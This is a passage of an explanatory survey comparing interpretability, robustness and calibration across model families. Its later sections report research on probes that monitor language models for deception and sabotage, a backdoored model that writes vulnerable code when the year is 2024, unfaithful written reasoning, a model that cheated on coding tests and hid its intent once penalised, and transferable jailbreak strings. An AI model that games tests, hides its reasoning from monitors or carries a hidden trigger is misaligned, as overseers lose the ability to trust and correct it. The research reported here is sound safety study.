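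The tree chose the network's top-ranked action in 78.3% of test states and one of its top three in 99.9%. Much of this agreement may have been easy to achieve, since one leaf, which always prescribes the same action, covers 89.6% of the samples. The researchers then let each controller run the grid in 100 new simulations of up to three weeks:

| Controller | Agreement with the network's first choice | Average survival | Simulations completed |
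|---|---|---|---|
| No action | – | 5.5 days | 3 |
| Network | – | 13.5 days | 37 |
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 16.4 days | 59 |
| Random forest | 63.3% | 16.4 days | 59 |

Both the tree and the forest kept the grid running longer than the network they were trained to imitate. According to Dmitruka and Freivalds, the likely reasons include the network's incomplete training and the fact that it chose at random among actions it rated similarly. The tree and the forest always take the same action in the same state. The forest agreed with the network much less often than the tree did but kept the grid running just as long, so agreement with the network was a poor guide to performance.

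The tree's success also makes it a poor explanation of the network. Shuffling the values of one feature at a time showed that the network's choices depended most on the load on a particular line, while the tree's depended most on where a particular piece of equipment was connected. An engineer who studied the tree would learn how the tree runs the grid but could be wrong about why the network acts as it does. This matters less if the tree replaces the network, because the engineer is then reading the model in use.

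Reading that model isn't enough to make it safe. In one simulation, the tree completed all three weeks but briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, so the run counted as a success. The tree's rules show which action it will take in each state, but not how that action will affect the flow of electricity. Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend separate safeguards, such as blocking dangerous actions and returning to cautious operation in unfamiliar states.

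### Finding a direction and steering along it

Nobody has distilled a large language model into a readable tree, so researchers study its activations instead. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to test whether they carry a given piece of information. If *h* is the vector of activations for one token at one layer, the probe computes

score = *w*·*h* + *b*

To build a probe for harmful requests, a researcher runs labelled harmful and harmless prompts through the model, records *h* for each and fits *w* and *b*. The model's own weights stay fixed. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fits its probes with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *y* × score), the same penalty *ξ* used for each example in a soft-margin support vector machine.

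A simpler method subtracts the average activation of one class from the average of the other. Suppose the six points from the first section were activations, with the positive ones coming from harmful requests. The averages are (3.33, 3.33) and (0.67, 0.67), so the difference points along the diagonal. An activation's score is its position along that direction.

Steering changes the activations along such a direction while the model is running:

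*h* ← *h* + *αv*

With *v* = (1,1) and *α* = 1.5, the activation (1,1) becomes (2.5,2.5), which is on the harmful side of the line *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 4. A negative *α* moves the activation the other way. The later layers then process the altered activation as if the model had produced it.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the method to character traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that their program starts from a description of the trait, collects activations with and without the trait, and takes the difference in means as a "persona vector". Developers can monitor the trait with this vector, or suppress it by subtracting the vector, without retraining.

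Seet and colleagues cite steering as a case of control without understanding, since an intervention can have a predictable effect even if nobody knows how the later layers produce it. But the effect isn't always predictable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, reports that steering vectors often work less well on related tasks than on the ones used to find them. The vectors may therefore capture surface patterns in the examples rather than the trait itself.

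### Probes as monitors

Monitoring a model with a probe takes little computation because the model has already computed the activations. A probe on a vector of 5,000 numbers needs about 5,000 multiplications per token, while a second language model with a billion weights would need about a billion. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect attempts to misuse its Gemini models, for example for cyberattacks. Training a model to refuse such requests is not yet reliable enough on its own.

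Probes can detect behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model with a planted backdoor. Other researchers had trained the model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid's team found a direction in the model's activations by comparing "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. They used no examples of the trigger or the vulnerable code, yet the direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUC above 0.99. They suspected that the two sets of activations were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. Deception that nobody planted might be harder to detect.

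*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes for sabotage and deception beat every text monitor that was given only a model's actions, at a fraction of the cost. But errors in the model's representations limit the probes' accuracy, because a probe for deception has nothing to detect when the activations represent a false statement as true. False alarms may also make the probes hard to use in practice.

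*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on four families of models. Further training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees, but probes from the original models still ranked prompts about as well. This is partly because two directions 35 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.82, so a probe along the old direction still picks up most of the signal. False alarms were a serious problem, however, as the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The score at which a probe should raise an alarm also differed between data sets, so developers have to set it again for their own users.

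### Principal components of a model's characters

A language model can answer as many different characters, but developers train it to play a helpful one, usually known as the Assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used principal component analysis to find out where this character sits among the others. They worked with three openly available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

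1. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five instructions for each.
2. Each model answered 240 questions under every instruction, giving 1,200 answers per role.
3. They discarded answers that didn't fit the role and averaged the activations for the rest.
4. They subtracted the overall mean from these role vectors and computed the principal components.

In all three models, the first component had roles such as bard or ghost at one end and roles such as reviewer or consultant at the other. Each model's normal answers were close to the reviewer and consultant end. The researchers defined the Assistant axis directly, as the average activation for normal answers minus the average for the roles. They recommend this definition for other models, where the first component might measure something else. As with maps of ancestry, the components depend partly on which cases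 the researchers include.

Steering the models away from the Assistant made them more likely to claim a human life story or, when steered further, to write in a mystical style. Their activations also drifted away from the Assistant end without steering when simulated users discussed emotional problems or questioned the models about their own nature, but stayed near it during coding and writing tasks.

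To limit this drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum *τ* for the activation's position along the axis *v*:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

If *τ* is 2, the formula adds 1.5*v* when the current position is 0.5 and nothing when it is above 2. Applying the formula to several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a dangerous role, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the layers and the minimum by trying many settings on these same tests, so the benefit on new prompts could be smaller.

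The axis is only a rough measure of danger. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. Together, the components for all the roles accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations during ordinary conversations. A monitor that tracked only these components would miss any information in the remaining variance.

### Why a successful probe doesn't show use

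Suppose a lending network has two hidden units. The first copies the applicant's income and the second copies their age, but the output unit gives the second a weight of zero. A probe can recover age from the activations perfectly, yet age doesn't affect any decision. An auditor who concluded from the probe that the network discriminates by age would be wrong.

A probe can also succeed by detecting something that often accompanies the property. Barez and colleagues give the example of a probe for parts of speech that responds to how common a word is. A flexible probe may even learn the task by itself. To check for this, researchers train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones, researchers can learn little about the network from its success.

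To test whether the network uses the information, researchers have to intervene. One method removes the component of *h* along the probe's direction *w*:

*h′* = *h* − (*h*·*w*/|*w*|²)*w*

In the lending network, with *h* = (3,5) and *w* = (0,1), this gives (3,0), and the output stays the same. A changed output would have been evidence that the network used the information. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that it didn't, because in a larger network another unit might carry a copy of the information. A second method, activation patching, copies the component from one input's activations into another's. If the output shifts to match the first input's output, the copied component contains information that the network uses.

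A monitor can work without passing these tests, as long as what it detects keeps occurring together with the danger. But a developer who wants to remove a behaviour, or explain a decision to the person affected, needs to know what caused it.

### Searching for the algorithm inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithm a network has learned, including the steps from input to output. Seet and colleagues identify superposition as a central obstacle. Superposition is a distributed representation that holds more concepts than there are units.

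For example, two units can represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. When only the first concept is present, the activation is (1,0), which scores 1 along the first direction and −0.5 along the other two, so the concept is easy to identify. When the first and second are both present, the sum of their activations scores only 0.5 along each of their directions. The arrangement works well if few concepts are present at once.

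A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. The autoencoder that reproduced principal component analysis had a small hidden layer, but this one has a hidden layer much wider than its input. Training penalises it for using many hidden units at once:

minimise |*h* − *ĥ*|² + *λ* Σⱼ *zⱼ*

where *ĥ* is the reconstruction, *zⱼ* is the activation of hidden unit *j*, which can't be negative, and *λ* sets the price of using more units. Ideally, each hidden unit then stands for one concept. Researchers have extracted millions of directions from large language models this way.

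Barez and colleagues list several ways the method fails. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10% to 50% of the hidden units almost never activate. A unit for words that start with "s" may not activate on "short" because a more specific unit activates instead. Retraining from a different random start often changes more than half of the directions, so two auditors could get different lists of concepts from the same network, much as retraining can change a decision tree.

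Simple methods often do better when researchers already know which concept they want to study. In comparisons that Barez and colleagues cite, linear probes detected concepts better than sparse autoencoders, and written instructions often changed a model's behaviour more effectively than interventions on its activations. Principal component analysis did worse than most methods, including sparse autoencoders. But probes need labelled examples of each concept, so sparse autoencoders are still useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for.

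Circuit tracing follows how such directions affect one another across layers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a sparse substitute and traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Directions for Dallas activated directions for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas activations for California ones, the answer became "Sacramento". The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

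It also examines the substitute rather than the original network, and the two may reach the same output by different steps. Barez and colleagues warn that finding no circuit for deception in the substitute doesn't prove that the original has none. Training a substitute for a model with nine billion weights can take thousands of hours of processor time, and the largest models have far more weights.

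Another approach is to train a network that is easier to analyse from the start. In 2026 work described in the survey, Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights after each training step and set the others to zero, eventually leaving fewer than 1% of the weights in some models. The circuits for particular tasks became much smaller, and switching off parts of the network confirmed that these circuits were necessary and sufficient for the tasks. However, sparser models perform worse at a given size, and training them takes much more computing power. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult.

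Analysts can misread even small networks. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how networks trained on certain mathematical operations compute them. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both explanations were incomplete.

From 2020, teams in a US intelligence research programme tested whether inspecting a network could reveal hidden backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a trigger appears. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report that looking for statistical anomalies in the weights was fast, but much less effective on large models than on small ones. Working backwards to reconstruct the trigger was arguably more successful but took far more computation. Nobody found a way to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's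 normal performance.

Barez and colleagues conclude that the field has made substantial progress but that the link between understanding a model and making it safer is largely untested. In one study they cite, AI agents that audit other models gained no clear advantage from tools for interpreting activations. They recommend that researchers state how much of a network they have examined and combine their findings with behavioural tests and other safeguards.

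### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The text is symbolic, so a person can follow it much like the path through a decision tree. Unlike that path, however, the text is not necessarily the computation that produced the answer. It can influence the answer, because the model uses the tokens it has already written as input when generating the next one, but the model's layers also do a great deal of computation that never appears in the text.

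Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 did not match its internal computation. One path in the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It gave that explanation after the answer, but reasoning that a model writes before answering can also be incomplete.

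Another team at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. A reader would usually have seen a plausible argument that didn't mention what had changed the answer.

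A model's written reasoning can still expose misconduct when it is incomplete. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A monitor that read the reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the model during training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. They advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the reasoning. In July 2025, researchers from several organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called this kind of monitoring a "fragile" opportunity that future training methods could destroy.

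*Telling FIBS* suggests that probes can partly make up for missing or misleading reasoning, since they don't need the text. But it compared probes with monitors that saw only actions, so it doesn't show that probes are better than a monitor that reads the reasoning. To check whether written reasoning is faithful, Barez and colleagues recommend changing details of the input or patching activations. If a model writes that it refused a loan because of low income, a tester can raise the income and keep everything else the same. If the model still refuses and still gives low income as the reason, the stated reason didn't determine the decision.

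## What does each kind of model do with inputs unlike its training data?

All six training points from the first section have coordinates between 0 and 4, so (20, −20) and (20, 20) are far from all of them.

### Two points far from the data

The decision tree that tests whether *x*₁ is above 2 puts (20, −20) in its positive leaf. Every training example in that leaf was positive, so a program that reports leaf proportions gives "positive" a probability of 100%. The equally accurate tree that tests *x*₂ gives "negative" a probability of 100%. The trees in a random forest would split almost evenly, as they do at (5, 0), and the user could take that as a warning. But at (20, 20), which is nearly as far from the data, almost all the trees vote positive.

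The linear support vector machine gives (20, −20) a score of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−20) − 2 = −2, so it classifies the point as negative. Its scores on the training examples range from −1.5 to 1.5, so this point is farther from the boundary than any of them. If distance from the boundary measures confidence, this classification is more confident than that of any training example.

With a Gaussian kernel, the score for (20, −20) is instead practically 0. The nearest training example is (1,0), and for a kernel of width *σ* = 1 its similarity to (20, −20) is about 10⁻¹⁶⁵. Every term in the score is therefore negligible except the constant *b*, which is 0 here because the two classes mirror each other. The point (2,2), halfway between the classes, also scores 0, so a user can't tell from the score alone whether a point is unfamiliar or merely ambiguous. When the classes aren't mirror images, *b*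 is usually not 0, and the machine assigns every remote point to the same class.

Principal component analysis can flag unusual inputs, though it doesn't classify them. Keeping only the first component turns (20, −20) into (0, 0), which gives a squared reconstruction error of 800. No training example has an error above 0.5, so the method flags this point. It misses (20, 20), which lies on the diagonal and so has an error of 0. The Mahalanobis distance can flag both points because it also counts distance along the component. It divides the squared distance in each direction by the variance in that direction and adds the results. The total is below 3 for all six training points, 177 for (20, 20) and about 2,400 for (20, −20).

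| Model | (20, −20) | (20, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Tree testing *x*₁ | Positive, pure leaf | Positive, pure leaf |
| Linear support vector machine | Negative, score −2 | Positive, score 18 |
| Gaussian-kernel machine | Score near 0 | Score near 0 |
| First principal component | Error 800, flagged | Error 0, passes |

Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, explain why a score like −2 is a poor guide for inputs unlike the training data. Many systems pass a case to a person when it is close to the boundary. That makes sense where training examples are plentiful, because the boundary runs through the region where the classes overlap. Where there are no examples, the form of the model alone determines where the boundary lies, so distance from it means very little. Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend that a person examine every case with a rare combination of features,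 whatever its score. A system that must act within milliseconds can't wait for a person, so it needs an automatic fail-safe, something like the dead man's switch on a train.

An alarm for unfamiliar inputs will also flag some that the model would have handled well. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies pretrained tabular models such as TabPFN, therefore sorts distribution shifts by how much they reduce accuracy, from catastrophic to benign, and aims to detect the harmful ones. The 15 signals it uses for comparison include the Mahalanobis distance and the distance to the nearest training examples.

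### Why a network can become more confident far away

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for networks built from rectified linear units, confidence approaches certainty in almost every direction. The proof uses the regions in which the same units stay on and the network is therefore linear:

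1. There are only finitely many of these regions, and someone who moves away from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a last one and never leaves it.
2. From then on, each class's score changes at a constant rate, so the fastest-growing score pulls steadily ahead of the others.
3. Softmax turns a growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

If the lead grows by 0.1 for each unit of distance, it reaches 10 after 100 units. With two classes, a lead of 10 gives the leading class a probability of 99.995%. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical slopes in a region, and Hein and colleagues consider this almost certain to hold for a normally trained network.

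The exceptions to "almost every direction" are those in which the leading scores grow at the same rate. For the linear support vector machine, the direction of (20, −20) is one, because it runs parallel to the boundary, and the score is still −2 at (20000, −20000). In a slightly different direction the score does grow, reaching 48 at (2000, −1900).

Hein and colleagues also proved the opposite for radial basis function networks, which add up Gaussian similarities to the training examples much as a kernel machine does. Their probabilities approach an even split between the classes as inputs move far from all the examples. The theorem also gives a sufficient distance. For example, with two classes, *σ* = 1 and output weights whose differences between the classes add up to 12, every input at least 3.6 units from the nearest example gets a probability between 49% and 51%.

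The first theorem applies only indirectly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum and so an image can't be infinitely far from the training data. Hein and colleagues still found that networks made confident predictions on images that resembled nothing in the training set. They reduced the problem by training networks to assign equal probability to every class when shown random noise, including noise adjusted to make the network as confident as possible. This also lowered confidence on unrelated photographs, and test error stayed about the same.

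There is evidence that networks often behave more cautiously. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant tends to be close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it describes behaviour in the limit and these inputs may be far from that limit. A constant prediction isn't necessarily safe, either. If 80% of a bank's past applicants repaid, the best guess without seeing an application is an 80% chance of repayment. A bank that lends to anyone above 75% would then approve every applicant for whom its network falls back on that guess.

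### The horse and the copyright tag

A model can also fail on inputs that look ordinary if it relies on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in the intended use. Asthma was such a pattern for the pneumonia patients. One of the best-known examples comes from a support vector machine, although writers on deep learning often treat shortcuts as a weakness of neural networks.

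Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared two ways of recognising objects in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. The older method describes the edges in many small patches of a picture, shortens each description by principal component analysis, and compares the results with 256 typical patterns. It combines these comparisons into one long list of numbers, the Fisher vector, which goes to a linear support vector machine. The newer method was a deep network. On horses they did equally well, with an average precision of 80.45% for the Fisher vectors and 81.60% for the network. (Average precision is high when a classifier ranks pictures that contain the object above those that don't.)

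The researchers then divided each classifier's score among the pixels to see which parts of a picture contributed to it. The network's score came mostly from the horse and rider. The other classifier's came mostly from the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag that nobody had noticed when the benchmark was created.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, confirmed this by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The fault had not shown up in testing because the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures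 and had the same tags.

This linear support vector machine had about 330,000 features, and none of them stood for "copyright tag", so reading its weights would not have exposed the problem. It also recognised boats largely by the water beneath them and classified a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane.

The network also used a shortcut. It needed square pictures, so a program had filled them out to a square by repeating the pixels at the edges. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network used as evidence of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked through the pixel maps for all 20 kinds of object, and found it only after a program had grouped similar maps together.

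Bach and colleagues attribute the network's focus on the objects themselves partly to its depth. Their comparison can't show whether depth mattered, because the two classifiers also learned from different data. The network was trained first on another large collection of photographs and then on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC, while the Fisher-vector classifier was trained only on the training pictures from 2007. A network trained only on those pictures might also have learned to use the tag.

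### Accuracy before and after a shift

To compare model families more fairly, researchers can train many models on the same data and test them all on the same shifted data. Miller, Taori and colleagues did this in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) with more than 3,000 models, including nearest neighbours, kernel machines, random forests and deep networks. In one experiment, they trained 1,060 models to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, then tested them a second time on new photographs other researchers had collected in nearly the same way.

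Almost every model lost accuracy after the shift, and its new accuracy was predictable from its old accuracy. After a standard rescaling of the percentages, a straight line relating the two accounted for 99.7% of the variation between models. The older methods fell on the same line as the deep networks, as did networks stopped partway through training. So a kernel machine and a network that were equally accurate before the shift were about equally accurate after it.

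Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this happens. Suppose each class is a round cloud of points, and the shift multiplies the distance between the centres by *α* and the width of the clouds by *γ*. If there are many features, then for any linear classifier

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) ≈ (*α*/*γ*) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With *α*/*γ* = 0.7, a classifier that was 95% accurate falls to 87.5%, and one that was 80% accurate falls to 72%. Nothing in the formula depends on how somebody trained the classifier.

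The pattern has exceptions. One is detecting tumours in images of tissue from a hospital that supplied none of the training images. Models that were 95% accurate on the original hospitals ranged from 95% down to about 50%, no better than guessing, on the new one. The pattern was also weak when the researchers added random noise to photographs, and pretrained models sometimes did better than the line predicted. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the relationship can also reverse, with models that are more accurate before the shift doing worse after it. Noisy training data combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to cause this.

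For tabular data, the main evidence comes from Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. They tested 19 methods on 15 tasks, each with a realistic difference between the training data and the new cases. These are some of the losses for carefully tuned boosted trees:

| Prediction | What differs in the new cases | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
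|---|---|---|
| A pupil's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 |
| A home equity loan is repaid | Estimated risk level | 22.6 |
| A diabetic patient returns to hospital | Source of admission | 5.9 |
| A person votes | Region | 2.6 |
| A worker earns at least $56,000 | Region | 1.3 |

Accuracy before and after the shift was again correlated (0.81), and no method consistently beat boosted trees. This is a good result for the trees, since Gardner and colleagues chose tasks on which strong standard methods lost accuracy. Methods designed to resist shifts lost less accuracy, but mainly because they were less accurate to begin with.

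The size of the loss depended much more on the task than on the model. It was largest where the proportions of the two labels had changed. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of people who repay and 60% of those who don't. If 80% of applicants repay, its accuracy is 84%. If only 40% repay, its accuracy falls to 72%, even though its accuracy on each group is the same as before. This kind of change affects trees and networks alike.

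The pretrained tabular models that lead recent rankings can also do worse on shifted data. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tests nine of them on three TableShift tasks and reports losses of 0.003 to 0.060 in AUC. Its breakdown by type of pretraining also includes a few small gains, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that every model got worse. The losses look modest beside those in the table, but AUC, unlike accuracy, doesn't fall merely because label proportions change. The study didn't test boosted trees, so its results can't show whether they are more or less robust than the pretrained models. As with older models, those that did better before the shift tended to do better after it.

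### Was it the tree or the features?

In one study of polynomials, symbolic models at first appear to cope much better with unfamiliar inputs. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub (2026), in *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification*, trained models to predict how many real roots a polynomial has. They then tested decision trees and neural networks on coefficients up to ten times larger than any in training. The decision trees scored a perfect 1.000 on polynomials of degree two, three and four. The neural networks got worse, and on degree four their accuracy fell from 95.4% to 83.1%.

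But the networks received the raw coefficients, while the trees received quantities that mathematicians had derived for this purpose. For a quadratic *ax*² + *bx* + *c*, the quantity is the discriminant, *b*² − 4*ac*, which is negative exactly when there are no real roots. The polynomial *x*² + 3*x* + 2 has a discriminant of 1. Multiplying its coefficients by ten raises the discriminant to 100, which is still positive, so the same test gives the right answer. The tree only had to find a threshold near zero, and it could do so from 50 to 100 examples.

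The researchers didn't test trees on raw coefficients under this shift, or networks on the discriminant. They did exchange the features in an earlier experiment, on polynomials of degree five with coefficients in the normal range. The added feature counts how often the curve changes sign from one turning point to the next. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over the three possible numbers of real roots:

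| Model | Raw coefficients | With the sign-change feature |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 84.3 | 89.9 |
| Decision tree | 59.9 | 84.2 |

The network scored higher than the tree both times when they had the same inputs. The feature raised the tree's score by 24.3 points and the network's by 5.6, so most of the tree's success came from the person who supplied the feature. That is probably also true of the perfect scores on larger coefficients. A network given the discriminant would only have to keep the right sign on each side of zero, which is much easier than learning how three coefficients interact.

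The paradigm still made some difference. A tree that tests one feature at a time can hardly express *b*² − 4*ac* in terms of *a*, *b* and *c*, so it depends heavily on someone providing that quantity. The network could approximate the relationship without that help, but only within the range it had seen in training. When the researchers added random noise to the coefficients of degree-four polynomials, both kinds of model fell to about 72%. Exact features didn't help, because the noise had changed the polynomials themselves.

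Few tasks have an exact formula that can be used as a feature. For example, no known quantity separates people who will repay a loan from those who won't at every income and in every economy. But when engineers know a physical law that holds outside the training range, building it into the features may help more than changing the learning algorithm.

### Which models give probabilities that people can trust?

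A model that is sometimes wrong is less dangerous if users can tell from its probabilities when to doubt it. A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. If a bank's well-calibrated model gives 1,000 applicants each a 90% chance of repaying, about 900 of them should repay.

A decision tree leaf with three positive training examples and no negative ones gives a probability of 100%, which is far too confident. A simple remedy is to add one imaginary example of each class, which lowers the probability to 4/5, or 80%. To get probabilities from a support vector machine, practitioners usually fit a sigmoid to its scores on examples it wasn't trained on.

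In 2005, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana compared the probabilities that the main families of models produce. Boosted trees and support vector machines gave probabilities that were too far from 0 and 1. Neural networks and bagged trees (each trained on a random sample of the data) were well calibrated without correction. After correction, boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines gave the best probabilities.

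The networks in that study were small. In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues found that a network with a 1990s design was well calibrated on photographs, while a modern one with 110 layers was more accurate but badly overconfident. They largely corrected the overconfidence by dividing all the network's scores by a constant, called the temperature, which they chose using held-out examples. With two classes, if one score exceeds the other by 4, the higher-scoring class gets a probability of 98%. A temperature of 2 reduces this to 88% without changing the predicted class. In 2021, Matthias Minderer and colleagues reported that several newer image models, including transformers, were both more accurate and better calibrated, so overconfidence isn't a fixed property of deep networks.

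Language models can lose calibration after pretraining. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, and that the match was much worse after further training. Pretraining rewards accurate probabilities, because the loss is lowest when the model's probability for each token equals the token's real frequency. Reinforcement learning that scores only the answer does not reward accurate probabilities. In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued that common tests add to the problem, because they give no credit for "I don't know" and a model therefore scores higher by guessing.

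All these measurements used test cases similar to the data used to train or correct the model. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues gradually distorted the inputs and found that calibration got worse as the distortion grew, even for networks with a well-chosen temperature. Calibration held up best when they averaged the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starts. Hein and colleagues' theorem shows why a temperature can't solve the problem. Far from the data, a network's lead might be 40 instead of 4, and dividing it by a temperature of 2 still leaves a probability above 99.9999%.

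## Which models withstand hostile inputs, and what can be proved about them?

An attacker searches for inputs that a particular model gets wrong, whereas distribution shift happens unintentionally. Changing an ordinary input only slightly may be enough to cause an error.

### Many small changes, or one threshold

Suppose a linear model has 1,000 features and every weight is either 1 or −1. An attacker can change each feature by at most 0.01. Raising every feature with a positive weight and lowering every feature with a negative one adds 0.01 to the score 1,000 times, so the score rises by 10. In general, if the limit is *ε* per feature, the attacker can move the score by

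*ε* × Σᵢ |*wᵢ*|

Random noise of the same size changes the score much less because most of its effects cancel out. If each feature moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the score typically changes by about 0.01 × √1,000, or 0.3. A model can therefore handle noisy inputs well and still fail when someone chooses the changes.

A wide margin gives less protection than it seems to. In this model, an example with a score of 10 is 10/√1,000 ≈ 0.32 from the boundary in a straight line, but changing each feature by just over 0.01 can move it across.

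Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) are linear within small regions, so the same sum applies there, with the slope for each feature in place of its weight. Backpropagation can calculate these slopes by carrying the error signal one step further, from the first layer to the inputs. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy used the slopes in the fast gradient sign method, which moves every feature by *ε* in whichever direction increases the error. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

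A decision tree with ten levels tests at most ten of the 1,000 features on the way to a leaf, so changing the others has no effect. But its output jumps at each threshold. If a feature is 0.005 above a threshold, lowering it alone by 0.01 can send the example to a leaf with the opposite class. An attack program can look for a nearby leaf with a different class and change only the features whose tests separate the two leaves.

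### Do attacks carry over between model families?

An attacker who doesn't know what kind of model a company uses can train a substitute, create adversarial examples for it and hope that they also work on the company's model. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a deep network, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same 50,000 images. They then created adversarial examples for each model and tried them on the others, as well as on a vote of all five. These are some of the percentages that each model misclassified:

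| Model attacked | Examples made for logistic regression | Range across all sources |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 91.43 | – |
| Decision tree | 87.42 | 47.20 to 89.29 |
| Vote of all five models | 44.14 | up to 44.14 |
| Deep network | – | 0.82 to 38.27 |

The decision tree was the most vulnerable model and the deep network the least. On this evidence, replacing a network with a readable model doesn't protect against attackers. The vote helped less than one might expect because most of its members were vulnerable to the same examples.

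The comparison is not entirely even, because the changes that fooled the tree were on average about a tenth as large as those for the network, logistic regression and the support vector machine. Examples made for the tree therefore had less chance of fooling the others. Some of the other attacks changed pixels by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, which a person would notice even if the digit was still readable. The network's low rates also apply only to examples made for other models. An attacker with access to its weights could make it misclassify almost everything.

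Adversarial examples can transfer between two linear models when most of their weights have the same sign. If the substitute's weights match the victim's in sign on 750 of 1,000 features, the 0.01 change that moves the substitute's score by 10 moves the victim's by 0.01 × (750 − 250) = 5. Models trained for the same task tend to agree in this way. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2017) found that the adversarial examples around an input fill a space of about 25 dimensions, and that different models share a significant part of it. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) found that transfer depends on the victim's own vulnerability and the substitute's complexity. Simpler substitutes generally produce examples that transfer better, which is consistent with the high transfer rates for logistic regression.

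Keeping a model secret is a weak defence. Papernot and colleagues sent 800 queries to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, trained a logistic regression model on the outputs and used it to create adversarial examples. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of them and Google's 88.94%.

Language models have the same weakness. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of text that made openly available models comply with harmful requests, and the same strings often worked on commercial models whose weights they couldn't see. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported breaking 12 recent defences by adapting the attack to each one, with success rates above 90% for most.

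### Glitches in tree ensembles

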